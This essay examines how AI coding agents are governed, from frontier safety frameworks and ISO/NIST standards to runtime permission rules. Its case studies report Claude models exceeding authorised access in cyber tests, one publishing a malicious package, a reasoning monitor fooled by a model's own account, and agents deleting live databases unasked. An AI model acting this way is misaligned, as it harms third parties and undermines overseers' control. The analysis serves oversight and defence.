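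OpenAI also gave up a planned release by making this decision, which is better evidence that internal standards have some force than any promise in a framework. But it's only one case. The public knows about the model that failed but has no comparable account of the faults OpenAI considered acceptable in the models it released. A developer who starts using GPT-6.2 Astra still needs to limit what the model can access.

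### The White House accord

The US government has begun to add outside checks, so far by agreement with the companies. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as a set of voluntary commitments.

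The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they have the minimum standards. This may be a sensible way to save time, but an auditor's name means little until we know what the auditor will check. If the standards are as specific as a good control in a management system, an auditor could ask Anthropic who is responsible for its internal logs, which systems they cover and who reads them. If the standards only require a company to have a process for internal oversight, the auditor will face the same problem as one who checks the bank against NIST's framework.

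The frontier safety frameworks and behaviour documents are also voluntary, but the companies face related legal requirements. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit emerging requirements, including California's law on frontier AI and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic also uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy. Anthropic's November statement has more legal weight than an ordinary blog post because investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus.

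### Why companies write their own rules

The companies' best argument is that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. A regulator would face the same difficulty with less information. OpenAI argues that publishing its first framework in December 2023, well before its models approached dangerous levels of capability, gave it a plan to work from when they did.

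Anthropic has a second argument for keeping some promises conditional. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It abandoned that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. This may be true, but every company can make the same argument, and a threshold that applies only when competitors also stop may never take effect.

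Critics object most to each company judging itself. The paper *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the framework's new capability levels and stricter security standard but finds its governance section thin, with heavy reliance on internal judgement and little outside accountability. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, have to approve the risk report only when its case relies heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those of other developers.

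Companies can also rewrite their rules as they approach a threshold. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The first weakened the policy by removing the unconditional commitment, while a later one strengthened oversight by giving the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic publishes each version, so critics can at least see what it changed.

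The events of November support both sides to some extent. Anthropic gave METR access that no law seems to have required, let it publish criticism, and then declared that it had met a threshold that requires it to do extra work. A company determined to avoid its own rules would probably have done none of this. But the public learned that the August report had understated the acceleration only because Anthropic let METR in, and the public still can't examine most of the evidence. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary for getting the report at all, but wants Congress to obtain the full version.

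Anthropic writes that, ideally, third parties would decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. Until then, it promises that a third party will review roughly once a year whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, this review will not cover whether the company's decisions were good.

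## Turning a standard's requirement into an enforceable rule

Before a harness can enforce a standard's requirement, someone has to turn the organisation's duty into a decision about a specific request, such as a call to run `npm publish`.

### What makes a rule enforceable

A program outside the model can enforce a rule if the program can detect an action before it happens, the rule is clear about whether that action is allowed, and people can tolerate the interruption when the program stops it. A ban on running `npm publish` from a laptop meets all three conditions. "Write clear code" fails the second, and a rule that made the agent ask before reading any file would fail the third.

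Most rules that developers write involve something a program could observe. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the instruction files of 64 popular projects into 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 told the agent what to do or avoid. Language models did the labelling, and people checked a sample of 100.

| What a program would have to observe | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
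| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let" |
| One command, file access or connection | 29% | "Never push to main directly" |
| Several events and how they relate | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing" |
| Reasoning or style, which it cannot check | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes" |

To judge an event it has observed, a check also needs the exact commands, paths or patterns, and only 26.4% of the observable rules gave them. For most of the others, someone first has to look in the repository, for instance to find which command runs "the full test suite". About 22% of all the rules were therefore both observable and complete as written (0.83 × 0.264). Yan's estimate of 4.4% is much lower because it covers only security rules and counts only settings that Claude Code already has.

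Agents with a narrow job are easier to control. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, found that fixed checks could enforce 74% of the requirements in three benchmarks for such agents, and that 95% of those requirements needed only simple checks. An airline's booking agent cancels a flight through one function, so a program can look up whether the passenger has already flown. A coding agent, by contrast, can publish a package by running the command, writing a script that runs it, or editing the release pipeline, so the 74% figure is a poor guide to coding agents.

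### Koch's method

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a method for deciding which parts of a standard should become runtime rules. The first step is to state the duty in plain words. The second is to rewrite it as a "control tuple" with seven elements:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here a is the actor, x the action, r the resource it affects, φ the condition, δ the decision, ε the evidence and o the owner. Koch applies this to a purchasing agent with the rule "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders". The agent is the actor, creating an order is the action, and the vendor's record is the resource. The condition is that the vendor is on the approved list. The decision is to allow or deny, the evidence is a signed record of that decision, and the procurement department is the owner. In other cases the decision could be to ask a person, log the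 action without stopping it, or rewrite the action.

The third step is to judge whether a runtime rule suits the duty, using six criteria. A runtime rule is a good choice when:

- the harm has to be prevented before the action runs
- the program can see the facts it needs in advance
- the rule is precise
- applying it takes little social or ethical judgement
- mistakes are hard to undo
- the log can show clearly what happened and who was responsible.

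The fourth step is to choose where the control belongs. It can be part of the design, such as a limit on the agent's credentials, or it can be a runtime check or a later audit. Ambiguous and high-impact decisions go to a person. A duty can need several of these. In Koch's example, a runtime check sends purchases above €5,000 to a person for approval, while the duty to rank suppliers fairly relies on the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review. The last step is to confirm that every control has evidence and an owner.

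Koch offers this as a design method and illustrates it with an invented case, but does not test it on a deployed agent. The method relies on public summaries of the ISO standards. Its rubric has no weights or pass mark, so two people could place the same duty differently. In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose a shorter test with four questions, but acknowledge that nobody has checked whether different people using it would reach the same answers.

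### "Only authorised people may release software"

Suppose the invoicing company also publishes a package that customers install to connect their own software to their invoices. Its managers adopt the rule that only authorised people may release software. Applied to coding agents, the tuple might look like this:

| Element | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| Actor | A coding agent working for a named programmer |
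| Action | Publishing a new version |
| Resource | The company's package in the public registry |
| Condition | A release manager has approved this exact version, and its tests have passed |
| Decision | Deny on programmers' laptops; ask a release manager in the release pipeline |
| Evidence | A record of the approval, the version and the result |
| Owner | The head of engineering |

To fill in the table, the company has to settle questions that the original sentence left open. The managers have to decide whether a release manager who tells an agent to publish has released the software personally. Here they decide that an agent may prepare a release, but only a pipeline on the company's server may publish it, after a release manager approves. They also have to decide what counts as a release. This rule covers the package, so the company needs a separate rule for its website.

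The duty largely meets Koch's criteria. Customers may install a bad version within minutes, so an audit after release would come too late. The pipeline can check the version, the test results and the approval. Deciding whether the release is a good idea still takes judgement, so the pipeline requires a person's approval.

The most important control is in the design. The company keeps the registry's access token in the pipeline and removes it from every laptop. It then adds a permission rule to the managed settings:

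```json
{"permissions": {"deny": ["Bash(npm publish *)"]}}
```

According to Soldani, a deny rule still matches if the model puts a variable assignment in front of the command. The rule would not catch a script that runs the command, but the script can't publish without the token. The rule also no longer interferes with releases, because nobody publishes from a laptop.

The instruction in AGENTS.md gives the agent an alternative to publishing: "Do not publish packages. To propose a release, change the version number and open a pull request labelled `release`."

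Under the review requirement, a release manager who did not start the agent's session must approve each release. Changes to the pipeline's own files need the same approval, because otherwise an agent could remove the approval step in an ordinary pull request and a busy colleague might not notice.

For the log entry, the company can borrow from Koch and Wellbrock, who list seven items that a system should record for any action with outside effects. An entry might read:

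```text
Identity:  release pipeline, for programmer P17
Rule:      REL-1, version 3; approval required
State:     commit 4f2a91c; all tests passed
Action:    npm publish, invoice-client 2.4.0
Approval:  release manager R2, 14:05
Result:    invoice-client 2.4.0 in public registry
Trace:     pipeline run 8812; agent session 3d07
```

The third line shows what R2 approved. Koch and Wellbrock describe a case in which an agent properly waits for approval, but the record doesn't tie the approval to a person or to the state of the system at the time. Even if the action was fine, nobody can show that afterwards.

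### "Assess impacts on affected people"

This duty comes from the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Suppose Claude Code fixes a login bug in the invoicing software and, as part of the fix, makes sessions last a week instead of an hour. If several people share a computer at a customer's front desk, anyone who sits down at it can now open the invoices.

The last two elements of the tuple are easy to fill in. The evidence is a written assessment, and the owner could be the product manager. The other elements are harder. The actor is the company, and the agent doesn't request an assessment through a tool, so the harness has no event to allow or deny. The people affected don't appear in any file the harness can check. The harness also has no condition to test, because the new session length doesn't show who shares a computer.

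The company can enforce something close to the duty. A check on the hosting platform could block any change to the login code until the pull request includes an impact assessment that the product manager has approved. The check would guarantee only that the document exists and has been approved. An agent could write it in seconds, and the check would pass even if nobody had thought about shared computers. The check is still worth having because it brings the change to a person's attention. The rest of the duty can't be enforced this way and depends on the product manager's judgement and later audits of it.

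A tool that translates policies should also be able to stop when it can't turn a duty into a rule. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a system for turning the written policies of agent "skills" into checks. It includes a prompt that instructs the model to output "Unsupported" when it cannot tie a rule to the available actions and terms. The company could then see which duties still need a person. If the tool had to produce a rule every time, it might produce only a check for a document, and the company might think the whole duty was covered.

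### From a project's rule back to a standard

The translation can also start from a rule that developers already use and look for the formal requirement it would serve.

| Project rule | Nearest formal counterpart | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Never commit secrets | SP 800-53's control on least privilege | Well, because a leaked key gives strangers access that nobody granted them |
| Disclose AI use | The AI RMF's outcome on keeping an inventory of AI systems | Partly, because an inventory lists systems and a disclosure marks one change |
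| Run the tests before finishing | SP 800-218, on secure software development | Well, but this is general software guidance |

The rule on secrets is the easiest to match to a standard. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company could adopt it as a control against unauthorised access and use a secret scanner's log as evidence.

The AI RMF's Measure function concerns the AI system, but running the tests checks the code, so one test run reveals little about the agent. The company could measure the agent by counting how often its agents reported a task as finished while tests were failing, and following the project's rule would produce the data.

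NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 have no real counterpart to disclosure by outside contributors. The bank can use disclosure lines to find code its own agents have written. An open-source project asks for them so that its maintainers can decide how to review a stranger's work. Both documents are written for organisations that manage their own AI, while the project is trying to manage the consequences of someone else's. A company that contributes to the project could treat the maintainers as a party whose requirements matter and make disclosure one of its controls, but a volunteer has no management system to add that control to.

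### Systems that turn text into checks

Several research systems try to automate parts of this work. Those below start from instruction files, access policies or rules that their designers wrote by hand, rather than from the text of a NIST or ISO document. Some then link the results to a standard.

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, converts instruction files into checks on shell commands, code patterns and the dependencies between parts of a program. If a rule needs judgement, a language model reviews the change and can only issue a warning. Sharma tested the system on 300 tasks from 12 projects, mostly in Python. For the test, a model wrote the AGENTS.md files from each project's existing documentation and settings.

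With feedback from the checks, 88.3% of the agent's final patches had no violations, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the file. With feedback from a second language model, the share was 50.3%, lower than with no feedback. The agent also solved slightly more tasks with the checks (57.3% against 53.0%).

The compliance comparison is biased towards ContextCov, however, because the same checks gave the agent feedback and decided whether the final patch complied. People reviewed 384 violations that the checks had reported in the projects' existing code and found that about one in six was a false alarm. Some of the improvement may therefore come from agents satisfying mistaken checks.

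The same problem affects tests of translated access policies. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) turns sentences such as "Nurses are allowed to read prescriptions" into Rego, a language for access rules. Of 485 statements, the system accepted 389 as clear policies and produced working code for 371. Of those, 305 allowed a request they should have allowed, and 367 refused one they should have refused.

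The figure for refusals is limited evidence that the rules work, because they refuse by default and a rule that never allowed anything would also pass those tests. The system also generates the tests from its own reading of the sentence, so if it misreads who may see the prescriptions, the rule and the test will contain the same mistake. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy recognise this risk and plan to separate the two. They attribute most of the failures on permitted requests to the test generator, not the rules.

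A translation can also be too strict to use. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent and replayed recorded sessions against the result. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the sessions in which the agent tried to change a record. Many of these blocks may be correct, because the recorded agents had not always followed the policy, which requires steps such as confirming each change. But the replay did not test whether an agent could still do its job under the rules. Mondl and colleagues warn from their field testing that developers switch protection off when the rules are too narrow.

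#### Rules about order and duties

The access rules that Mondl and colleagues generate apply to one request at a time, so they cannot yet enforce "run the tests before committing". Enforcing that rule requires tracking earlier events. Zheng and colleagues built a system that does this in the operating system, where it also detects commands inside scripts. It can block `git commit` unless the test command has already succeeded, and give the agent the command to run. In their benchmark, it resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as four other approaches and added 1.9% to the running time of agent tasks.

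The agent itself writes the concrete rule, because it has already read the repository and found the test command. It may write a weak rule by mistake, but it cannot loosen rules loaded before it started. *Tether* (2026) reports on another system that tracks earlier actions. The system caught every violation in two coding benchmarks, with false alarms in 2.3% to 5.0% of cases, but these figures cover only the sessions whose actions it could model.

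Many formal duties require a further step after a permitted action. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, a system built for such cases. Its rules can permit or forbid an action, attach a duty to it, or waive that duty. For example, a rule can allow an agent to install software on a company machine but require it to notify the head of security afterwards. AgenticRei records the duty and raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline, but it cannot make the agent send the notice.

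The prototype decides in under 10 milliseconds, fast enough to check every action, but it only simulates credential verification. Joshi and colleagues support their other claims with worked examples. They also match some of AIUC-1's controls to types of rule. For instance, the control on unauthorised agent actions becomes a set of prohibitions that apply unless a rule gives permission.

Rel(AI)Build, described in Madatha (2026), *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, goes furthest towards controlling a whole software project. It divides the work into phases and keeps each phase open until the required reviews and security scan are complete. It also rejects agent definitions that someone has altered or that request forbidden tools. In a test, it caught all 45 violations that Madatha planted. Madatha stresses that this shows only that the checks detect what he built them to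 detect, and is not evidence about real projects.

Rel(AI)Build also depends partly on the agent's cooperation. The system links each requirement to the files and tests that implement it, but the agent has to report those links. A later check can find unreported files, but only after the edits have happened. Madatha maps the mechanisms to the NIST AI RMF's four functions, placing the permission levels and audit log under Govern, for example. This mapping is too coarse for an auditor to tell whether the company has met a particular outcome.

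### When a precise rule stands in for a broad duty

Even a rule that works perfectly can mislead people about the duty behind it. Suppose the invoicing company's security dashboard shows a green light next to "only authorised people may release software", but the rule covers only one package, and the website updates itself whenever someone merges a change. Managers who trust the light will stop asking about releases, whereas they might have kept asking if the duty had remained a sentence in a policy. Koch's test for this is "policy fidelity", which is whether the control keeps the meaning of the original duty.

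Even a rule that covers the right action can fail. Koch and Wellbrock describe a purchasing agent that relies on an out-of-date record and orders from a supplier that is no longer approved. They also describe a rule so coarse that it blocks a legitimate emergency purchase. The invoicing company could run into the first problem if a former employee is still on the list of release managers, and the second if an urgent security fix is ready while every release manager is asleep.

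Sharma defends strict translation. ContextCov turns "Use pnpm", an instruction to use one package manager, into a ban on three others throughout the project, even if the author meant only one folder. Sharma argues that developers learn from a wrong block that their instruction was vague, and can then fix it. This argument is reasonable for package managers, because the author had something precise in mind and can write it down, but it doesn't help with a duty to assess impacts, because no rewording will produce a condition that a program can test.

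The danger is greatest when the company forgets the duty behind the rule. ContextCov stores the original sentence beside each check, so a reader can at least compare them. The invoicing company could do the same for REL-1 and note that the rule does not cover the website. Once a year, the head of engineering could also ask a programmer without release rights to try getting a harmless change to customers by any route. If the change reaches them, the company has found a kind of release the rule omits.

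## What each level misses

The invoicing company's yearly test can reveal a gap in one rule. This table lists the answers to the five comparison questions for all six kinds of rule, to show the gaps between them.

| Rule | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What it governs | What happens on a breach | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Maintainers, developers or employers | Nobody directly, because it addresses the model | How the agent works on a project | Nothing, unless a reviewer notices | The file's history, but rarely proof that it loaded |
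| Permission file | Developers or administrators | Anyone whose harness reads it | Single actions | The harness refuses or asks | Session records, often only on the developer's machine |
| Contribution policy | Maintainers | Contributors | Proposed changes and discussion | A closed pull request or a ban | The public review and the commit history |
| NIST's AI RMF | A government agency | Nobody, because it is voluntary | How an organisation manages AI risk | Nothing from NIST | Whatever the organisation chooses to document |
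| ISO/IEC 42001 | A committee of two standards organisations | Organisations that want the certificate | The management system for AI | A demand for correction, or loss of the certificate | Assessments, the statement of applicability and audit records |
| Frontier safety framework | The AI company | The same company | Training and release of models | Criticism, and legal consequences only where a law or contract applies | Published versions and risk reports, partly redacted |

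Only a permission file, of the six, can stop an action by itself. Maintainers can refuse a change that breaks their contribution policy, but only if they notice the breach. The other four depend on the model's cooperation or on what people in an organisation do.

None of the six covers how an outside service handles an agent's command. When an agent sends a hosting company a valid request to delete a database, the company's software determines whether to delete it immediately, after a delay or not at all. A customer can consider this when choosing a supplier, and ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on suppliers, but the hosting company sets its own rules.

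### Claude models in real systems

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment had been left connected by mistake.

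One model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), 15 real systems installed the package before PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later.

The prompts served as the instruction file here. They contained a false statement about the environment and set no limits on where the models could search. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). The advice also suits AGENTS.md, because an instruction like "do not touch production" still applies after someone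 changes a setting that makes "the agent cannot reach production" false.

The isolated environment should have enforced the limit, and Anthropic admits it relied largely on this single layer of defence. The models also ran without their usual cyber safeguards, which is normal in tests of what a model can do.

Formal rules applied to Anthropic as a company. In January 2025, it had announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, describing it as independent validation of a framework that included "rigorous testing and monitoring" (Anthropic, 2025). It is unclear from the announcement whether the certificate covered a partner's test environments. Frontier safety frameworks call for testing models before release, but in this case the harm was caused by tests that were part of Anthropic's regular pre-release work.

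Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which is hard to dispute. But isolation can also fail. Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI disclosed in July that its own models had escaped from an isolated test environment.

A clear written limit may not have been enough. In July, Anthropic thought it probably would have been, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When Anthropic replayed parts of the sessions with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. When it gave Mythos 5 stronger signs that its surroundings were real, the model barely changed its behaviour, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.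 The two tests altered different things, so they don't allow a fair comparison between the models, but the Mythos 5 result is a good reason not to rely on written limits alone.

Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that block actions | Catch these behaviours reliably |
| Cyber classifiers released with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
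| Auto-mode classifiers, as used in Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that review the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |

The monitor that reviewed the reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A human or automated reviewer that relies on an agent's account of its own actions can repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic ran these checks itself on incidents it already knew about, so the results may overstate how well the monitors would catch new ones.

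Anthropic had records of all these sessions but had generally reviewed only samples of its test transcripts. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a January incident, which Anthropic found only after assembling more transcripts for METR in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything, and might never have found out without the transcripts.

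Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to attack anything. The next incident began with a routine programming task.

### A deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it hit a credential problem. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the database, using an access token from a file unrelated to the task.

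PocketOS's project configuration and Cursor's own instructions to the model both contained written rules, and Crane says that both sets failed. One rule forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover the action. A careful programmer would have seen that the reason for the rule still applied, but a permission rule translated word for word from it would have allowed the deletion.

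When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not those rules played any part in its actions.

Railway confirmed the deletion in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) but disagreed with Crane on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens were available, but the sign-up steps did not make the choice obvious and the easiest path gave more access than the work required. Crane also believed the recent backups were gone and restored a three-month-old copy, but Railway had other copies elsewhere and later recovered the data.

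They agree on the facts that explain the harm. The agent could read a PocketOS token that allowed it to delete PocketOS's live data, and Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately. Deletions made by hand in Railway's dashboard took effect only after 48 hours. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, and the 48-hour delay would have made it reversible. Railway extended the delay to its API within days.

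The least-privilege control in NIST's SP 800-53 is the formal rule that fits best. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could do more. Anyone who seriously applied the control would have had to check what the token could do. Frontier safety frameworks don't cover accidents on this scale. PocketOS's contribution policy, if it had one, would not have helped either, because the agent never submitted the deletion as a change for review.

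### An outage at Amazon Web Services

Amazon's case is harder to interpret because the company confirms the outage but disputes that AI caused it. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their cloud spending, went down in one region. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had set out to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

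Both accounts can be true. A role with too many permissions made the damage possible, and an agent may still have taken a step that most engineers would have avoided. Amazon's reply doesn't rule this out, because even if any tool could trigger the fault, some may be more likely to.

Amazon told The Stack that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected". The authorisation request and the role's permissions were both controls, and by Amazon's explanation the permissions were the one that failed. If the role had covered only what the engineer needed, a mistaken approval would have done little damage.

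Amazon Web Services also held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. One month before the outage, it passed its first surveillance audit with no findings, according to Patil in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. The four services named in the announcement include neither Kiro nor Cost Explorer, so the result does not show that the auditors missed the problem. But a customer who thought "no findings" applied to Amazon's use of coding agents would have been mistaken. Kiro is now covered by another of the company's certificates, under the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, according to Nagaraj, Raval and Parab in *Kiro adds ISO/IEC 27001:2022 coverage*.

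After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by agents as well as people. In Koch's terms, the rule has an action and a resource but no clear actor. The outage was small, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption.

### The argument that project rules are enough

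A developer who distrusts formal standards could argue as follows:

1. The people who write a project's rules know its hazards.
2. Their rules act where the work happens.
3. They can change the rules as fast as the tools change.
4. A project with good rules of its own therefore doesn't need a formal standard.

The first premise is true of hazards inside the repository. A maintainer knows which command publishes the package and which folder holds customer data, and a standards committee does not. The premise is weaker where the project depends on somebody else's system. Crane knew PocketOS's software well but did not know how much access one Railway token gave. No standards committee knew about the token either, but a committee can require least privilege without that knowledge, and the requirement gives somebody inside the company the job of finding out what the token can access.

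The second premise is only partly true of instruction files, which reach the agent at work but often fail to change what it does. In July 2025, for example, a Replit agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, according to its user's account in Fortune (2025). Permission rules constrain the agent more firmly, but their patterns miss commands written in another form. The best defense of the premise is that developers also set up containers, narrowly scoped tokens and branch protection, which limit what the agent can do regardless of what text the model receives. If "project rules" includes these measures, the premise is strong for a company that controls its programmers' machines but weaker for a volunteer project.

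Developers act faster than standards bodies. Railway closed its gap within days, while NIST has yet to publish its guidance on securing agents. But both Railway and Amazon acted after the damage, and developers can weaken their rules as easily as they strengthen them. A programmer with a deadline can delete a deny rule in the same pull request that adds the feature it was blocking. The repository's history will show who deleted the rule, but that helps only if someone else reviews the change.

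Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also require that the people who write the rules bear the harm themselves or answer to those who do. A developer who accepts a small risk of losing a test database is making a reasonable personal choice, but PocketOS's rental companies had no part in such a choice.

### The argument that formal standards are enough

The opposite argument is that if an organisation meets a formal standard, its management can treat programmers' own files as a detail and leave them to the programmers. Standards provide accountability because they require an organisation to name the people responsible for each risk and to show evidence that its measures work, and they apply across the whole organisation.

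Naming a responsible person helps when that person controls the cause. In the Claude tests, Anthropic wrote the prompts and its partner, Irregular, built the environment. A misunderstanding between them left the internet connection open. Even if each company had had a manager responsible for test safety, checking the connection might still have been nobody's job. Supporters of standards can fairly reply that a well-run management system also covers suppliers. Anthropic's new conditions for outside testers do this, and include a check before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated. But a general requirement to "manage supplier risk" would not have closed the connection unless someone had turned it into that specific check.

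The requirement for evidence has a similar weakness, since a certificate doesn't show what a company's agents can reach today. But requiring evidence also gives formal standards a real advantage over project files. Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could find its incidents, warn the affected organisations and give METR material for an independent investigation. PocketOS had the agent's explanation and its founder's reconstruction. A small company that had to show an auditor its session records would at least have to start collecting them.

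The weakest of the three premises is that formal standards cover the whole organisation. Organisations choose the scope of their certificates, as Amazon's case shows, and NIST lets them choose which outcomes to pursue. Large customers can demand a wide scope, and some probably do, but then their protection comes from their bargaining power as much as from the standard. A rental company that pays a small monthly fee has very little bargaining power.

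The argument also leaves programmers to translate the standard's duties into settings. If management treats the settings as a detail, perhaps nobody will check whether they match those duties.

### Volunteer projects and people outside them

Some projects have no organisation to certify. A few volunteers who maintain a library may have no common employer, no budget for an audit and no manager who could accept a risk on the project's behalf. NIST's framework is free to read, but many of its outcomes assume an organisation with policies and assigned roles. A maintainer with two spare hours a week would do better to protect the main branch and keep the publishing token where no agent can read it.

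Companies that use the library can treat it as a supplier's product under their own management system, scan each new version and delay updates, which covers part of the gap. Individual users rarely do any of this and depend on shared services such as the package registry. In the Claude tests, PyPI removed the malicious package without knowing anything about Anthropic or its tests, but 15 systems had already installed it. The removal did not depend on any rule the package author controlled. Railway's 48-hour delay is a similar shared protection that covers every customer on the platform, including those who have never written a rule for an agent.

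The people least involved with the rules may suffer most. The morning after the PocketOS deletion, drivers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of the drivers. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some of PocketOS's newer customers were still paying for accounts that no longer existed in the restored database. Neither the drivers nor the rental companies could have known that a coding agent had access to their data.

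Formal standards do better here. AGENTS.md covers the driver at the rental desk only if its author happens to think of one, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 requires an assessment of the effects on individuals and groups. That assessment could have warned PocketOS that losing the database would stop its customers' businesses. But it could also have rated the risk as very unlikely, because nobody at the company knew what the token could do. PocketOS needed both the impact assessment to identify who would suffer and the technical check to establish how easily it could happen.

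### How many organisations govern their coding agents

Both arguments assume that organisations have rules and apply them. The most relevant survey covers AI coding assistants, a wider group than agents, and comes from a company with something to sell. Black Duck, which makes code-security tools, paid the research firm UserEvidence to question 831 software engineers and operations staff in March 2026. All of them worked at organisations with at least 500 employees. They described their organisation's approach as follows:

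| Approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Fully governed: formally approved, centrally managed and actively monitored | 30% |
| Structured: approval policies exist, but monitoring is limited | 44% |
| Guided: informal guidelines, with varying enforcement | 20% |
| Informal: developers adopt tools individually, with limited oversight | 6% |

About three-quarters therefore report a defined policy, but fewer than a third say anyone actively monitors whether people follow it. Full governance may be rarer than the reported 30%, because executives may be as optimistic about oversight as they are about productivity. Among executives, 74% reported a major productivity improvement from AI assistants, against 38% of technical contributors such as developers. More than half of the respondents were senior leaders or executives, and only 13% were technical contributors. The sample also leans heavily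 towards technology companies (78%), so it is a poor guide to hospitals or government offices.

Black Duck also argues that governance is worthwhile, because 90% of the fully governed group reported a major gain in efficiency, compared with 44% of everyone else. The survey can't show that governance caused the difference. Well-run companies may be better at both governance and efficiency, and an executive who thinks highly of the company is likely to rate it well on both. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind*, calls the survey independent. UserEvidence ran it, but Black Duck benefits if readers conclude they need more oversight tools.

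*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a November survey in which only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. The publisher LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The 14% is compatible with Black Duck's 30%, because a company can monitor its tools closely and still have no agreed standard for judging what they produce.

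The professional association ISACA asked about AI of every kind, not just coding agents. According to its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 38% of organisations have a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier, while 25% have no active policy. ISACA sells training and credentials in AI auditing, so it too benefits if policies seem to be lacking. Its respondents work in fields such as auditing, security and privacy, and may know the written policies better than the programmers' settings.

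Their answers about emergencies are more worrying because these are the people who ought to know. More than half (56%) did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting one down. NIST's framework lists a shutdown mechanism among its outcomes. Such a mechanism would not have saved the PocketOS database, which was deleted in nine seconds, but it could have limited the harm in the Claude tests, where each run lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours.
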